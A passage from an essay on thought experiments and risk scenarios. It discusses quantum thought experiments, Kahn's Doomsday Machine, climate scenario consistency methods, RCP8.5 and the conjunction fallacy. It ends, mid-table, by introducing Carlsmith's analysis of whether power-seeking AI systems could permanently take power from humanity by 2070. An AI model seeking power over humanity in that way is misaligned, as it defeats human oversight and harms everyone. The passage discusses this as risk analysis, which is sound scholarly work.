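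Stöltzner (2001), in *The Dynamics of Thought Experiments*, uses this history to argue that thought experiments can be valuable even if they don't lead to a real experiment. He points out that even the path from EPR to Aspect's test was long and needed a great deal of new technology and mathematics. EPR would have looked like a failure in 1960 to anyone who judged it by whether it had produced a test.

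### Schrödinger's cat and Wigner's friend

Later in 1935 Erwin Schrödinger shut an imaginary cat in a steel chamber with a Geiger counter and a speck of radioactive material. Within an hour, there is an even chance that one atom of the material decays. If one does, the counter releases a hammer, which breaks a flask of poison. Quantum mechanics describes the atoms as being in a superposition, a combination of having decayed and not having decayed. If we apply the same mathematics to the whole chamber, it ends up in the state

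√½ (|no decay⟩|cat alive⟩ + |decay⟩|cat dead⟩).

Each part has a probability of one half, the square of √½. Schrödinger called the case ridiculous and used it against people who accepted that atoms could be indefinite as long as ordinary objects were not, because the counter and the hammer make the cat's condition depend on the atom's.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin later analysed the problem as a conflict between three claims: that the wave function describes a system completely, that it always changes according to Schrödinger's equation, and that a measurement has one definite result. Any two are compatible, but all three together imply that the cat is definitely alive or definitely dead and also that nothing about the cat determines which. The contradiction is as clear as the one in Galileo's stones, but the dispute continues because, for each claim, some respectable physicists are willing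 to drop it.

In 1961 Eugene Wigner replaced the cat with a friend who measures a particle in a sealed laboratory and gets 0 or 1. Wigner, outside, describes the whole laboratory as a superposition of a friend who has seen 0 and a friend who has seen 1. He thought this absurd, because it left his friend in "a state of suspended animation", and concluded that quantum mechanics does not correctly describe conscious observers. He later decided that it fails for all large objects, conscious or not. Nurgalieva and Renner compare how different interpretations treat the friend:

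| Interpretation | What the friend saw | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bohmian mechanics | One result, fixed by where all the particles started | The wave function is a complete description |
| Many worlds | Both results, each in its own branch of the universe | A measurement has one definite result |
| Conventional Copenhagen | One result if she counts as an observer, and none if she counts as part of the quantum system | The equation applies to everything, observers included |
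| Neo-Copenhagen | One result from her own viewpoint, though Wigner may describe her as a superposition | One description is right for everybody |

The Copenhagen interpretations divide the world into a quantum system and an observer whom we describe in ordinary language. In the conventional version everyone has to draw the dividing line in the same place, but nobody says where it goes in Wigner's story. The neo-Copenhagen version lets each person draw her own. It also shows that Maudlin's three claims depend on a further assumption, that a single description holds for everyone.

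In 2025 the journal *Nature* asked physicists which interpretation of quantum mechanics they favoured, and more than 1,100 replied. The Copenhagen interpretation came first with 36%. About 17% preferred views on which the wave function represents information, 15% preferred many worlds and 7% Bohmian mechanics. Only about a quarter were confident that their favourite was correct. Respondents were self-selected, so the exact shares don't mean much, but no interpretation had a majority ninety years after Schrödinger published his cat thought experiment.

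### Frauchiger and Renner's four agents

In 2018 Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner published a case in which people who reason about one another with quantum mechanics reach contradictory predictions. Alice, in a sealed laboratory, tosses a quantum coin that shows heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. She sends a particle to Bob in another sealed laboratory. After heads its spin points down, and after tails it is in an equal superposition of up and down. Bob measures whether it points up or down. Then Ursula, outside, makes a special measurement on the whole of Alice's laboratory, and Wigner makes one on the whole of Bob's. Each gets "ok" or "fail". Quantum mechanics appears to license three inferences:

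- If Ursula gets "ok", Bob found "up".
- If Bob found "up", the coin showed tails.
- If the coin showed tails, Wigner will get "fail".

So whenever Ursula gets "ok", Wigner should get "fail". But if we apply quantum mechanics directly to both laboratories, the probability that both get "ok" is 1/12.

Frauchiger and Renner trace the contradiction to three premises: agents may use quantum mechanics to predict what happens to other agents, they may adopt one another's certain conclusions, and each measurement has a single result. Many-worlds theorists reject the third premise. Neo-Copenhagen physicists refuse to combine conclusions that agents reached from different viewpoints. Bohmians reject the inference from tails to "fail" because their theory requires reasoning from the wave function of the whole universe. Other critics object that Ursula's measurement disturbs Alice's records, so a conclusion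 about the coin may no longer hold when Wigner measures.

Nurgalieva and Renner think such cases make the choice of an interpretation a question of physics, since different interpretations predict different results. That is true in principle, but nobody knows how to isolate a laboratory with a person inside well enough for someone outside to measure it as a single quantum system.

### Is a disputed thought experiment a poor one?

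In 2003, the philosopher Jeanne Peijnenburg and the physicist David Atkinson proposed conflicting intuitions and question-begging conclusions as two signs of a poor thought experiment. They considered most thought experiments in philosophy, and some in science, to be poor. Galileo's thought experiment about tied stones shows neither sign.

Daniel Cohnitz attacked this view in 2006. In their reply, *On poor and not so poor thought experiments*, Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2007) first clarified that they do not expect a decisive experiment to settle every dispute in physics, though they think one could settle Galileo's. The engineer Simon Stevin dropped two lead balls, one ten times as heavy as the other, about 30 feet onto a plank. The heavy ball takes about 1.4 seconds to fall, so by Aristotle's rule the light one should land some 12 seconds later, but Stevin heard them hit the plank together.

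Peijnenburg and Atkinson then defend what they had written about Newton's bucket. Newton hung a bucket of water from a twisted rope and let it spin. At first the bucket turned while the water stayed still and flat. Later the water turned with the bucket and climbed the sides. The surface was flat while the water moved relative to the bucket and curved when it did not, so that motion can't explain the shape. Newton explained the curve by saying that the water turns relative to absolute space. Einstein imagined two bodies of fluid in space, one spherical and one flattened, and looked for the cause of the difference in the distant matter of the universe. Peijnenburg and Atkinson regard Newton's bucket and Einstein's fluid bodies as one thought experiment with two contradictory conclusions.

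Cohnitz replied that Newton and Einstein agree about the details of the bucket experiment and only offer rival explanations of the same observations, which can happen with any data. Peijnenburg and Atkinson answer that these explanations have no empirical content, and that Einstein admitted he had failed to build his into general relativity. Their answer is fair if the claim is that water in an otherwise empty universe would stay flat, since nobody can check that. It is less fair to Ernst Mach, from whom Einstein took the idea and who said that nobody knows how the experiment would turn out if the bucket's walls were several leagues thick. General relativity does predict that any large rotating mass has a slight effect of this sort on nearby objects, and the satellite Gravity Probe B measured the earth's effect.

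The last disagreement is about consciousness. In a story by Frank Jackson, Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what red looks like, which suggests that the physical facts are not all the facts. David Chalmers imagined zombies, creatures physically identical to us that have no experiences. Cohnitz claims that philosophers share the intuitions that Mary learns something and that zombies are conceivable, and disagree only about what follows. Peijnenburg and Atkinson reply that if some philosophers infer a conclusion from an intuition and others infer its negation, they actually disagree about the intuition itself.

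That reply is weak. Two jurors can disagree about whether the defendant is guilty without casting doubt on their shared view that the glove is his. The reply would also imply that Einstein and Bohr disagreed about the results of the EPR measurements, when they agreed about them completely. But Cohnitz picked a bad example in Mary, because some philosophers deny that she learns anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Daniel Dennett's version, in which the first coloured object Mary sees is a bright blue banana. She immediately objects that she is being tricked, because she knows that bananas are yellow and knows all the physical effects of seeing yellow and blue. If Dennett is right, people who think that Mary learns something have failed to imagine how much she already knew.

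We need to know what people disagree about before we call a thought experiment poor. If they can't agree on its output, they have nothing to interpret. But a thought experiment has already been useful if people agree on its output and not on how to resolve it, as with EPR and Schrödinger's cat.

### Can the judges be trusted?

Disagreement about a thought experiment's result is a serious problem when the result depends only on the reader's judgement. As Häggqvist complains, we can then only tell a doubter to think again. Bokulich and Frappier's *On the Identity of Thought Experiments* cites growing evidence that people's intuitions vary with culture, training and social position. If so, a result that seems obvious to one group of readers may not be repeatable by another.

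Agreement between judges is weak evidence too, because experts can agree on a mistake. Bokulich and Frappier give the example of Bell, who asked his colleagues at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, about two rockets joined by a thread. Most of the theorists gave the wrong answer. They could find their mistake by calculating, but we can't calculate what Mary would learn.

 

### Assumptions about nature

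McAllister (2004), in *Thought Experiments and the Belief in Phenomena*, argues that a thought experiment counts as evidence only for people who believe that a few stable patterns, which he calls phenomena, underlie the variety of events. They must also believe that actual events show these patterns only imperfectly and that science should look for them. Galileo held these beliefs. He thought that every real fall combines the phenomenon of free fall with accidents such as the body's shape and the movement of the air. He polished bronze balls and smoothed the grooves they rolled in to reduce the accidents, and where polishing was not enough, he removed them in thought.

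Galileo's Aristotelian opponents wanted to describe events as they happen, including accidents. They mostly answered his thought experiments with reports of real events, such as a heavy body landing before a light one, or a stone falling from a ship's mast and landing overboard. McAllister thinks both positions were legitimate. He finds the same division among historians today. Some military historians believe people behave in regular ways, so they ask what a general would have decided with better information. Art historians usually treat events as unique and seldom ask such questions.

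Norton replies that a science only has to allow claims about what would happen in other circumstances, and almost every science does. He cites Aristotle himself, who imagined adding many times the earth's weight to one side of the earth and worked out how everything would then move. McAllister regards most such passages in Aristotle as reasoning from hypotheses and analogies, a practice much older than Galileo's experiments.

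McAllister's claim fits Galileo's frictionless track well, because someone who cares only about real balls has no reason to be interested in one that never stops. It fits the tied stones less well. McAllister defends the Aristotelians in that case by saying that heavier bodies do fall faster in everyday conditions. But the rule Galileo attacked makes speed proportional to weight, and Stevin's lead balls refute that in everyday conditions too. People who care only about real events also have as much reason as anyone else to change a set of claims that contradicts itself.

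### One story, two theories

Two people may also apply different theories to the same story. In 2001 the philosopher Alisa Bokulich argued that a thought experiment can still work when this happens, and one of her examples was the rockets and the thread.

Two rockets stand 100 metres apart, one behind the other, with a 100-metre thread stretched between them. They fire at the same moment, accelerate identically to four-fifths of the speed of light, and then coast. In 1959 Edmond Dewan and Michael Beran used special relativity to show that the thread breaks. At that speed moving bodies contract to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of their length. A free thread would therefore shrink to 60 metres, but the rockets are still 100 metres apart, so this one snaps. Many people think it would hold, because the rockets keep the same distance.

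An observer who moves at the rockets' final speed must agree that the thread breaks, although for her the thread ends up at rest and has no reason to contract. The explanation is that, for her, the rockets don't fire together:

| | For an observer at the starting point | For an observer at the rockets' final speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between the rockets before firing | 100 m | 60 m |
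| Distance between them afterwards | 100 m | 167 m |
| Length of the thread afterwards, if it were free | 60 m | 100 m |

Before the rockets fire, she sees them moving backwards at four-fifths of the speed of light. If the acceleration is very abrupt, the front rocket comes to rest 0.44 microseconds before the rear one. In that time the rear rocket falls another 107 metres behind, so the gap between them grows to 167 metres, which a 100-metre thread can't span.

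In 1976 Bell reached the same answer with the older theory of Hendrik Lorentz, in which light travels through an ether and there is a true state of rest. In that theory, bodies contract because motion through the ether changes the forces that hold them together. The thread breaks because it contracts while the gap doesn't. Special relativity has no ether, so the two theories describe the world in incompatible ways, yet they agree about the thread. This is a difficulty for Brown's view that the mind perceives laws of nature in some thought experiments, because someone can see that the thread must break without seeing which theory's laws are true.

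People who hold different theories draw opposite conclusions from Newton's bucket. Mach accepted that the water climbs, but he thought it did so because it moves relative to the earth and the stars, so he didn't take the bucket as evidence of absolute space. Norton's view implies that, as with the photon box, there are two thought experiments here because there are two arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that rivals would then be talking past each other, but they stop doing so once they find the premise they disagree on.

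Letitia Meynell, who like Sartori builds on Walton's account of make-believe, offers a more practical way to look for that premise. According to Bokulich and Frappier, we can use her account to ask whether someone has applied a rule of inference wrongly, whether the rules are unclear, or whether people dispute them. The theorists at CERN had applied the rules wrongly. Newton and Mach disagreed about the rules themselves, as they did with the spheres, so working through the bucket experiment more carefully would not have resolved their disagreement.

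### Thought experiments in opposed pairs

Sometimes the stories differ as well. Norton collects pairs of thought experiments with contradictory results. In one pair, about the size of the world, the Greek philosopher Archytas imagined standing at its edge and stretching out a hand, much as Lucretius later imagined throwing a spear, and concluded that space has no end. Aristotle imagined a pointer that reaches outwards from the centre of the heavens and turns with them. If the heavens were infinite, the pointer would sweep through an infinite distance in a single day, so he concluded that they are finite. Both arguments fail because they rest on false assumptions. Archytas and Lucretius assumed that anything finite has an edge, and Aristotle assumed that the heavens turn.

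Another pair concerns a spinning disk. Einstein imagined measuring it with short rods that turn with it. Suppose that when the disk is at rest, 100 rods fit across it and about 314 fit around the rim. If the rim moves at six-tenths of the speed of light, the rods along it contract to 0.8 of their length, so about 393 now fit. The rods across the disk don't contract, because they lie at right angles to the motion. The circumference is now 3.93 times the diameter instead of 3.14, so the disk's geometry is not Euclidean. An opponent can object that the rim contracts together with the rods, so 314 still fit and the geometry is still Euclidean. But if the disk keeps its radius, its rim can't get shorter, so the material has to stretch, which makes room for the extra rods.

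Norton also mentions an infinitely large helicopter rotor. The larger a rotor is, the more slowly it needs to turn to give the same lift, so an infinite one apparently gives lift without turning at all. But a rotor that isn't turning pushes no air. The mistake is to assume that whatever holds for larger and larger rotors also holds for an infinite one.

At least one member of such a pair must be wrong, but the pair itself doesn't show which. Someone has to find the bad premise, and in these three cases it is possible to do so. Where disputes have lasted longer, one or more of the following causes is usually present:

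| Cause | Example | What would end the dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unspecified mechanism | Szilard doesn't say what moves the partition for Maxwell's demon | A description of every working part that both sides accept, including the energy it uses |
| Contested idealisation | The partition is as warm as the gas but doesn't jiggle | A calculation or experiment that shows how the result changes as the idealisation is relaxed |
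| Several possible resolutions | Schrödinger's cat, where physicists can drop any of three claims | An experiment on which the resolutions disagree, as Bell found for local theories |
| Unclear target | Galileo's tied stones, which may be about real falling bodies or only about Aristotle's theory | A statement of which system the result is meant to be true of, and in what respect |

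## Checking a risk scenario for internal consistency

People describe catastrophes for two purposes. Some want to expose a flaw in a policy or theory, and their catastrophe is a thought experiment that doesn't have to be likely. Others want to help governments prepare for something that may really happen, so their scenario has to be plausible as well as consistent. People easily assume that a consistent scenario must also be plausible.

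### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn was a nuclear strategist at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he attacked the popular thesis that nuclear war is too horrible and mutually annihilating to consider. The thesis was comforting because it implied that the horror of war would prevent it. It also suggested that a country could save money on other defences.

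According to Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn imagined a machine to dramatise the orthodox view of nuclear war as instant, automatic and unstoppable. For perhaps ten billion dollars, engineers bury a device that can destroy all human life and connect it to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the device, and nobody can stop it.

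The Hudson Institute, which Kahn helped to found, lists the six qualities that he wanted in a deterrent. The machine has nearly all of them:

| Desired quality | Does the machine have it? |
| --- | --- |
| Frightening | Yes, it kills everyone |
| Inexorable | Yes, nobody can call it off |
| Persuasive | Yes, an enemy can't hope that the other side will lose its nerve |
| Cheap | Yes, it costs about a fifth of what the US military spent in 1960 |
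| Not prone to accidents | Yes, Kahn supposes |
| Controllable | No |

Kahn still called the machine "totally unsatisfactory", in a passage that Quotewise's *Herman Kahn* reproduces. Deterrence can fail, and if it fails here, the machine kills too many people and kills them too automatically. Giving decision-makers control over the machine would not be enough, because no government would want to spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. (Kahn was less sure about the Soviet Union.)

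If we should judge a deterrent only by how well it deters, we should want the machine. We don't want it, so we should not judge a deterrent by that alone. This argument works against anyone who is unwilling to build the machine, but it isn't a strict reductio, because someone who is willing to build it can keep the thesis without contradicting himself.

Some invented numbers can illustrate what the thesis leaves out. Suppose ordinary nuclear forces fail to prevent a war once in 1,000 years on average, and such a war kills 100 million people. Suppose the machine fails only once in 10,000 years on average, but kills all three billion people alive in 1960. The ordinary forces would then lead to an average of 100,000 deaths a year and the machine to 300,000, even though the machine fails a tenth as often.

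A defender of the thesis could object that real nuclear forces aren't like the machine, because leaders can hold back some weapons and many people might survive. But the defender then has to accept that it matters how leaders would fight a war and how many people would survive, and those were the questions Kahn wanted strategists to study.

People who retold the story often left out Kahn's rejection of the machine. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built one, and the title character explains that he once commissioned a study of the idea from the "Bland Corporation". Times Higher Education's *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth* calls the machine Kahn's most notorious concept and the ultimate extension of mutual assured destruction, the policy of deterring an attack by threatening to destroy the attacker. Someone who read only that description could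 easily think Kahn was proposing the machine.

Others have treated the machine as a forecast. Journalists have compared it to Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that could order a missile launch after an attack had killed the country's leaders, though a crew in a bunker apparently kept the final decision. Perimeter is evidence of what governments are willing to build, but it has little bearing on Kahn's argument, which depends only on the judgement that nobody *should* want the machine.

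### What the IPCC asks of a scenario

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario in *Definitions and Role of Scenarios* as a "coherent, internally consistent, and plausible description of a possible future state of the world" and adds that it is not a forecast. The IPCC (2007) also cites the definition from its 2000 *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES), which likewise requires a coherent and internally consistent set of assumptions.

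Climate scientists need emissions scenarios because they can't calculate future temperatures without assuming how much greenhouse gas people will emit. For the IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES), six modelling teams produced 40 scenarios from four storylines. The IPCC called all 40 equally valid and assigned them no probabilities.

Lloyd and Schweizer (2013), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, describe how the storylines were developed. A group of experts picked two key uncertainties: whether the world would globalise or split into regions, and whether it would pursue conventional economic growth or sustainable development. This gave four combinations, and the group discussed what population, income, energy use and other factors would look like in each. In the storyline called A2, for example, globalisation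 reverses, economies grow slowly, the population becomes large and people keep burning cheap fossil fuels.

Storylines of this kind are hard to check for consistency. The experts don't write down why they think slow growth goes with a large population, so nobody else can repeat the exercise. Joseph Alcamo, who first suggested combining such stories with computer models, admitted this. Researchers can use the models to check some of the numbers, but the models leave out factors like the quality of government, which only the story describes. Lloyd and Schweizer also doubt that anyone can keep track of a dozen interacting factors in their head, and cite research on how groups pressure dissenters into silence.

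### Cross-impact balance analysis

In 2006 Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published a method that replaces the group discussion with many small judgements and a calculation. According to ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, at the University of Stuttgart centre where he developed it, the method suits subjects that people understand only qualitatively but that are too complex to analyse mentally. It works as follows:

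1. **Choose the descriptors.** These are the factors that make up the scenario, such as population or income.
2. **Give each descriptor a few states**, such as low, medium and high. A scenario picks one state for every descriptor.
3. **Collect judgements about influence.** For each pair of states, an expert considers whether knowing only that X has state x would be a reason to expect that Y has state y, or a reason to expect that it doesn't. The answer is a positive or negative number, or zero if there is no direct influence. The numbers go into a table called a cross-impact matrix.
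4. **Add up the influences.** For a given scenario, the analyst takes the rows of the states it contains and adds them up column by column. The total for each state is its impact balance.
5. **Apply the consistency rule.** As *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) states it, a scenario is consistent if, for every descriptor, the chosen state has the highest balance, with ties allowed.
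6. **Score the failures.** If some descriptor breaks the rule, the analyst subtracts the balance of its chosen state from the highest balance. The largest such gap is the scenario's inconsistency score.

Consider an invented country with three descriptors: how it generates electricity (coal or renewables), its climate policy (weak or strong) and what renewables cost there (high or low). Suppose that experts give the following judgements, on a scale from −3 to +3:

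| Influence of | Coal | Renewables | Weak policy | Strong policy | High cost | Low cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | | | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Renewables | | | −1 | +1 | −3 | +3 |
| Weak policy | +1 | −1 | | | +1 | −1 |
| Strong policy | −2 | +2 | | | −1 | +1 |
| High cost | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 | | |
| Low cost | −3 | +3 | −1 | +1 | | |

For instance, the +2 in the top row means a country that burns coal is likely to have a weak climate policy, perhaps because its mining companies lobby for one.

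Take the scenario with coal, a strong policy and high costs. For electricity, the strong policy counts against coal (−2) and the high cost counts in its favour (+2). Coal gets a balance of 0 and so do renewables, and since the rule allows ties, coal passes. For policy, coal and high costs together give a weak policy +3 and a strong one −3. The scenario assumes a strong policy, so it is inconsistent, with a score of 3 − (−3) = 6. The same calculation for all eight scenarios gives:

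| Electricity | Policy | Cost of renewables | Inconsistency score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | Weak | High | 0 |
| Coal | Weak | Low | 6 |
| Coal | Strong | High | 6 |
| Coal | Strong | Low | 10 |
| Renewables | Weak | High | 6 |
| Renewables | Weak | Low | 4 |
| Renewables | Strong | High | 8 |
| Renewables | Strong | Low | 0 |

So the country has two consistent futures. In one, it burns coal and builds few wind and solar plants, so it never learns to build them cheaply and keeps burning coal. In the other, it builds many wind and solar plants, which makes them cheaper to build, so it keeps building them instead of burning coal. An analyst can also start from an inconsistent scenario and repeatedly move each descriptor to the state that the other descriptors promote most strongly. Starting from coal, a strong policy and high costs, this leads to the coal future in one step, because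 the strong policy is dropped.

Real matrices are much larger. Schweizer and Brian O'Neill used 13 descriptors with three states each, which required 1,404 judgements and produced about 1.6 million scenarios. Experts filled in only the parts they knew about, at a rate of 108 judgements or more an hour. Lloyd and Schweizer report that the quality of government had a large effect on how hard it would be for societies to adapt to climate change, although most of the experts had never modelled it. A computer can check every scenario if there are no more than about ten billion. A German study of obesity had 43 descriptors with two states each, or 8.8 trillion scenarios, so the researchers checked a random sample.

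### What kind of inconsistency the method finds

A scenario can fail the test and still be possible, so Lloyd and Schweizer go too far when they call such a scenario a contradiction. They reason that it assumes one thing and implies its opposite. One of their examples is a world with low education, high income and a small population. It scores 33 because, in the descriptor that fits worst, the most strongly promoted state has a balance of 13 and the assumed state has −20. But people can be both rich and badly educated, and a small country with a lot of oil could be like that for decades.

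The contradiction appears only if we also assume that the experts' judgements are right and that every descriptor ends up in the state those judgements most support. A critic can therefore defend an inconsistent scenario by rejecting a number in the matrix. The method's main advantage over a group discussion is that the critic can see which number to reject.

The assumption that descriptors settle into their favoured states is a particular problem for catastrophes. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, which applies the method to interacting global crises, says that the method identifies possible *stable* futures. A famine or a government's collapse may be a brief transition between two stable conditions, so a scenario that describes one can fail the test even though such transitions happen quite often.

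### The earlier emissions scenarios

In a 2012 study, Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler applied the method to the SRES scenarios. They found that the four main storylines differed widely in internal consistency, although the IPCC had presented all the scenarios as equally valid. They also found that SRES contained too few scenarios in which the world develops in a highly carbon-intensive way.

Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* gives more detailed results from her doctoral thesis, an earlier version of the work. She found that some very carbon-intensive futures, with emissions that might exceed anything in SRES, were perfectly consistent and stayed consistent when she changed the judgements. The scenarios with the lowest emissions, which rely on a rapid move away from fossil fuels, became much more consistent when she assumed that global environmental policy had a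 stronger influence on energy systems. This suggests that their poor score came partly from judgements about policy, which experts can reasonably disagree about.

She concluded that the SRES scenarios were not equally plausible as descriptions of long-term trends. Other researchers had recently observed that global emissions were following the highest rates the IPCC had considered, which seemed to support her warning about carbon-intensive futures. Lloyd and Schweizer went further and wrote that, in this method, demonstrated internal consistency makes a scenario plausible.

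The invented country shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose foreign factories start making very cheap solar panels. Whatever the country does, this adds 4 to the balance of low costs and subtracts 4 from the balance of high costs. In the coal future, the balance of high costs falls from 3 to −1 and the balance of low costs rises from −3 to 1. The coal future is now inconsistent, and only the renewable one remains consistent. The original calculation was correct, but its matrix didn't include the foreign factories.

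### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

For the IPCC's assessment of 2013 and 2014, researchers replaced the SRES scenarios with four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs. *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal* (2017) explains that the RCPs project radiative forcing, the change in the earth's energy balance in watts per square metre, and that the energy models behind them provide long-term outlooks for oil, gas and coal. RCP8.5, the best-known high-emissions scenario in climate science, reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100.

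RCP8.5's designers wanted a pathway higher than about 90% of the published scenarios without climate policy. Such a pathway is useful to climate modellers because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. The storyline that Keywan Riahi and colleagues described in 2011 is consistent enough. The population reaches 12 billion by 2100, incomes grow slowly, and technology improves little, so the world burns a great deal of coal.

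RCP8.5 came to be called "business as usual" for several reasons. The other three pathways assumed some climate policy, so RCP8.5 was the only one that could show what would happen without any. Riahi and his colleagues themselves called it a conservative business-as-usual case. Many later researchers compared RCP8.5 with a low pathway and described the difference as the benefit of climate policy, which made the high pathway look like the expected future. The IPCC (2014) had explained that baseline scenarios, which assume no new climate policy, are "counterfactual constructions" and not predictions. It also placed these scenarios between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, so RCP8.5 was at the upper end even among scenarios with no new policy.

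In January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers in *Nature* to stop presenting RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome. They pointed out that it would require burning about five times as much coal by the end of the century, more than some estimates of recoverable coal. Renewable energy had become much cheaper, and they thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. They accepted studies of extreme outcomes as long as researchers labelled them as such. They also thought coal use might have peaked in 2013, but it has since risen to new records, though it is nowhere near on course for a fivefold increase.

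Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total human carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of RCP8.5. They also argued that RCP8.5 was the best match until mid-century under existing and announced policies, and that its emissions in 2100 were still plausible.

The match over those fifteen years is weak evidence because the pathways had hardly separated by 2020. By the same measure, the next closest pathway, about 7% too low, was RCP2.6, in which the world takes drastic action against climate change. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match until mid-century depended on high emissions from deforestation and other land use, while expected fossil fuel emissions were well below those in RCP8.5. If they are right, the defence resembles the example of the town with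 two water tanks, where two errors cancelled out and the conclusion was still true. Cumulative emissions can match RCP8.5 for a while without the huge expansion of coal that the scenario requires later.

Schwalm and his colleagues have a good reason to use RCP8.5 for some purposes. Warming up to 2050 depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air, regardless of whether it came from a power station or a burning forest. A city planning its flood defences for 2050 can therefore use a pathway with the right total even if the pathway is wrong about 2090, but a study of damage in 2090 can't use such a pathway.

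The successor scenario gives another reason not to rely on consistency. In the newer set of storylines, energy models reached 8.5 watts per square metre without climate policy only with very rapid economic growth, a population below eight billion in 2100 and almost everyone rich. This is nearly the opposite of the original story. Both stories are consistent and lead to the same forcing, but both require people to keep burning more fossil fuel while alternatives get cheaper.

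That successor, SSP5-8.5, was the high scenario in the sixth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research groups run the same scenarios on their climate models to compare the results. For the seventh round, CMIP7, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues proposed a new set of scenarios in 2025 and published the final design in 2026. They consider emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 now implausible because of the falling cost of renewables, the climate policies governments have adopted and recent emissions trends. Their highest scenario has lower emissions than SSP5-8.5 and assumes that governments abandon existing policies.

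Dropping RCP8.5, the old high-emissions scenario, does not rule out the warming that went with it, because emissions are only one of the things that determine how hot it gets. If the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is in most models, or if thawing soils and dying forests release a lot of carbon, lower emissions could still produce some of the temperatures that researchers used to study with RCP8.5.

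## From a consistent scenario to a judgement of probability

The IPCC assigned no probabilities to its emissions scenarios, but a city deciding how high to build a flood wall needs some idea of which futures are likely. If it has only a set of well-told scenarios, it may judge their likelihood by how convincing they sound. This is a poor guide, because adding detail to a scenario often makes it more convincing but can never make it more probable.

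### The forecasters in Istanbul

Any year in which the Soviet Union invades Poland and breaks off relations with the United States is also a year in which it breaks off those relations. A break, with or without an invasion, must therefore be at least as probable as an invasion and a break together. In general, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and people who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether professionals respect this rule. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts at companies, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen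 that year. Everyone chose from nine values, ranging from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more". The forecasters also answered a question about oil. A few months earlier, 245 Canadian students had answered one about a flood. The table gives geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Outcome in 1983 | Cause added in the other version | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
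| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

In each case, people gave the narrower event the higher probability. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to ask how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than how likely both are. An invasion would make a break in relations fairly likely, and people start from that high figure and don't lower it enough. Similarly, a lawyer who guesses at a motive makes the case against a defendant more coherent, although each guess adds something that could be false.

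### Criticisms of the conjunction fallacy

One objection is that people misread the question. Someone who sees both statements might take "they suspend relations" to mean "they suspend relations without an invasion". The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this can't have happened in Istanbul, because each group saw only one statement.

But using separate groups also means that no individual forecaster broke the rule. Suppose an invasion of Poland has a probability of 5% and would lead to a break one time in ten, and that without an invasion the probability of a break is 0.1%. The probability of an invasion and a break is then 0.5%, and the total probability of a break is about 0.6%. A forecaster who never thinks of Poland will answer 0.1%, while one who reads about Poland will answer 0.5%. With these invented numbers, the detailed scenario brings people closer to the true probability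 because it reminds them of something they had overlooked.

This can't be the whole explanation, because people make the same mistake when they see both options. In one experiment, 125 students bet real money on a sequence of colours turning up when they rolled a die with four green faces and two red ones. They could bet on red-green-red-red-red or the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't turn up unless the shorter one does, yet 65% bet on it, apparently because it had a more typical share of greens. The bet didn't use the word "probability" or join two events with "and", so misunderstanding those words can't explain the students' choice. The fallacy is real, even if the forecasters' answers are not clear evidence of it.

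According to Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made a different criticism, arguing that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves looked for wordings that reduce the error. A forecaster can imagine 10,000 versions of 1983 and count how many include a break in relations. The averages from Istanbul then come to 14 versions with a break and 47 with an invasion and a break, which makes the mistake hard to miss. Gigerenzer's point is therefore good advice for anyone judging a scenario, but it doesn't make judgements formed without such help any more reliable.

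### Carlsmith's estimate

A forecaster can also write down every step of a story and give each a probability. In April 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did this for a catastrophe caused by AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered whether AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He counted this as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduced the value of the futures open to humanity. His argument has six premises, and each percentage assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

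| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
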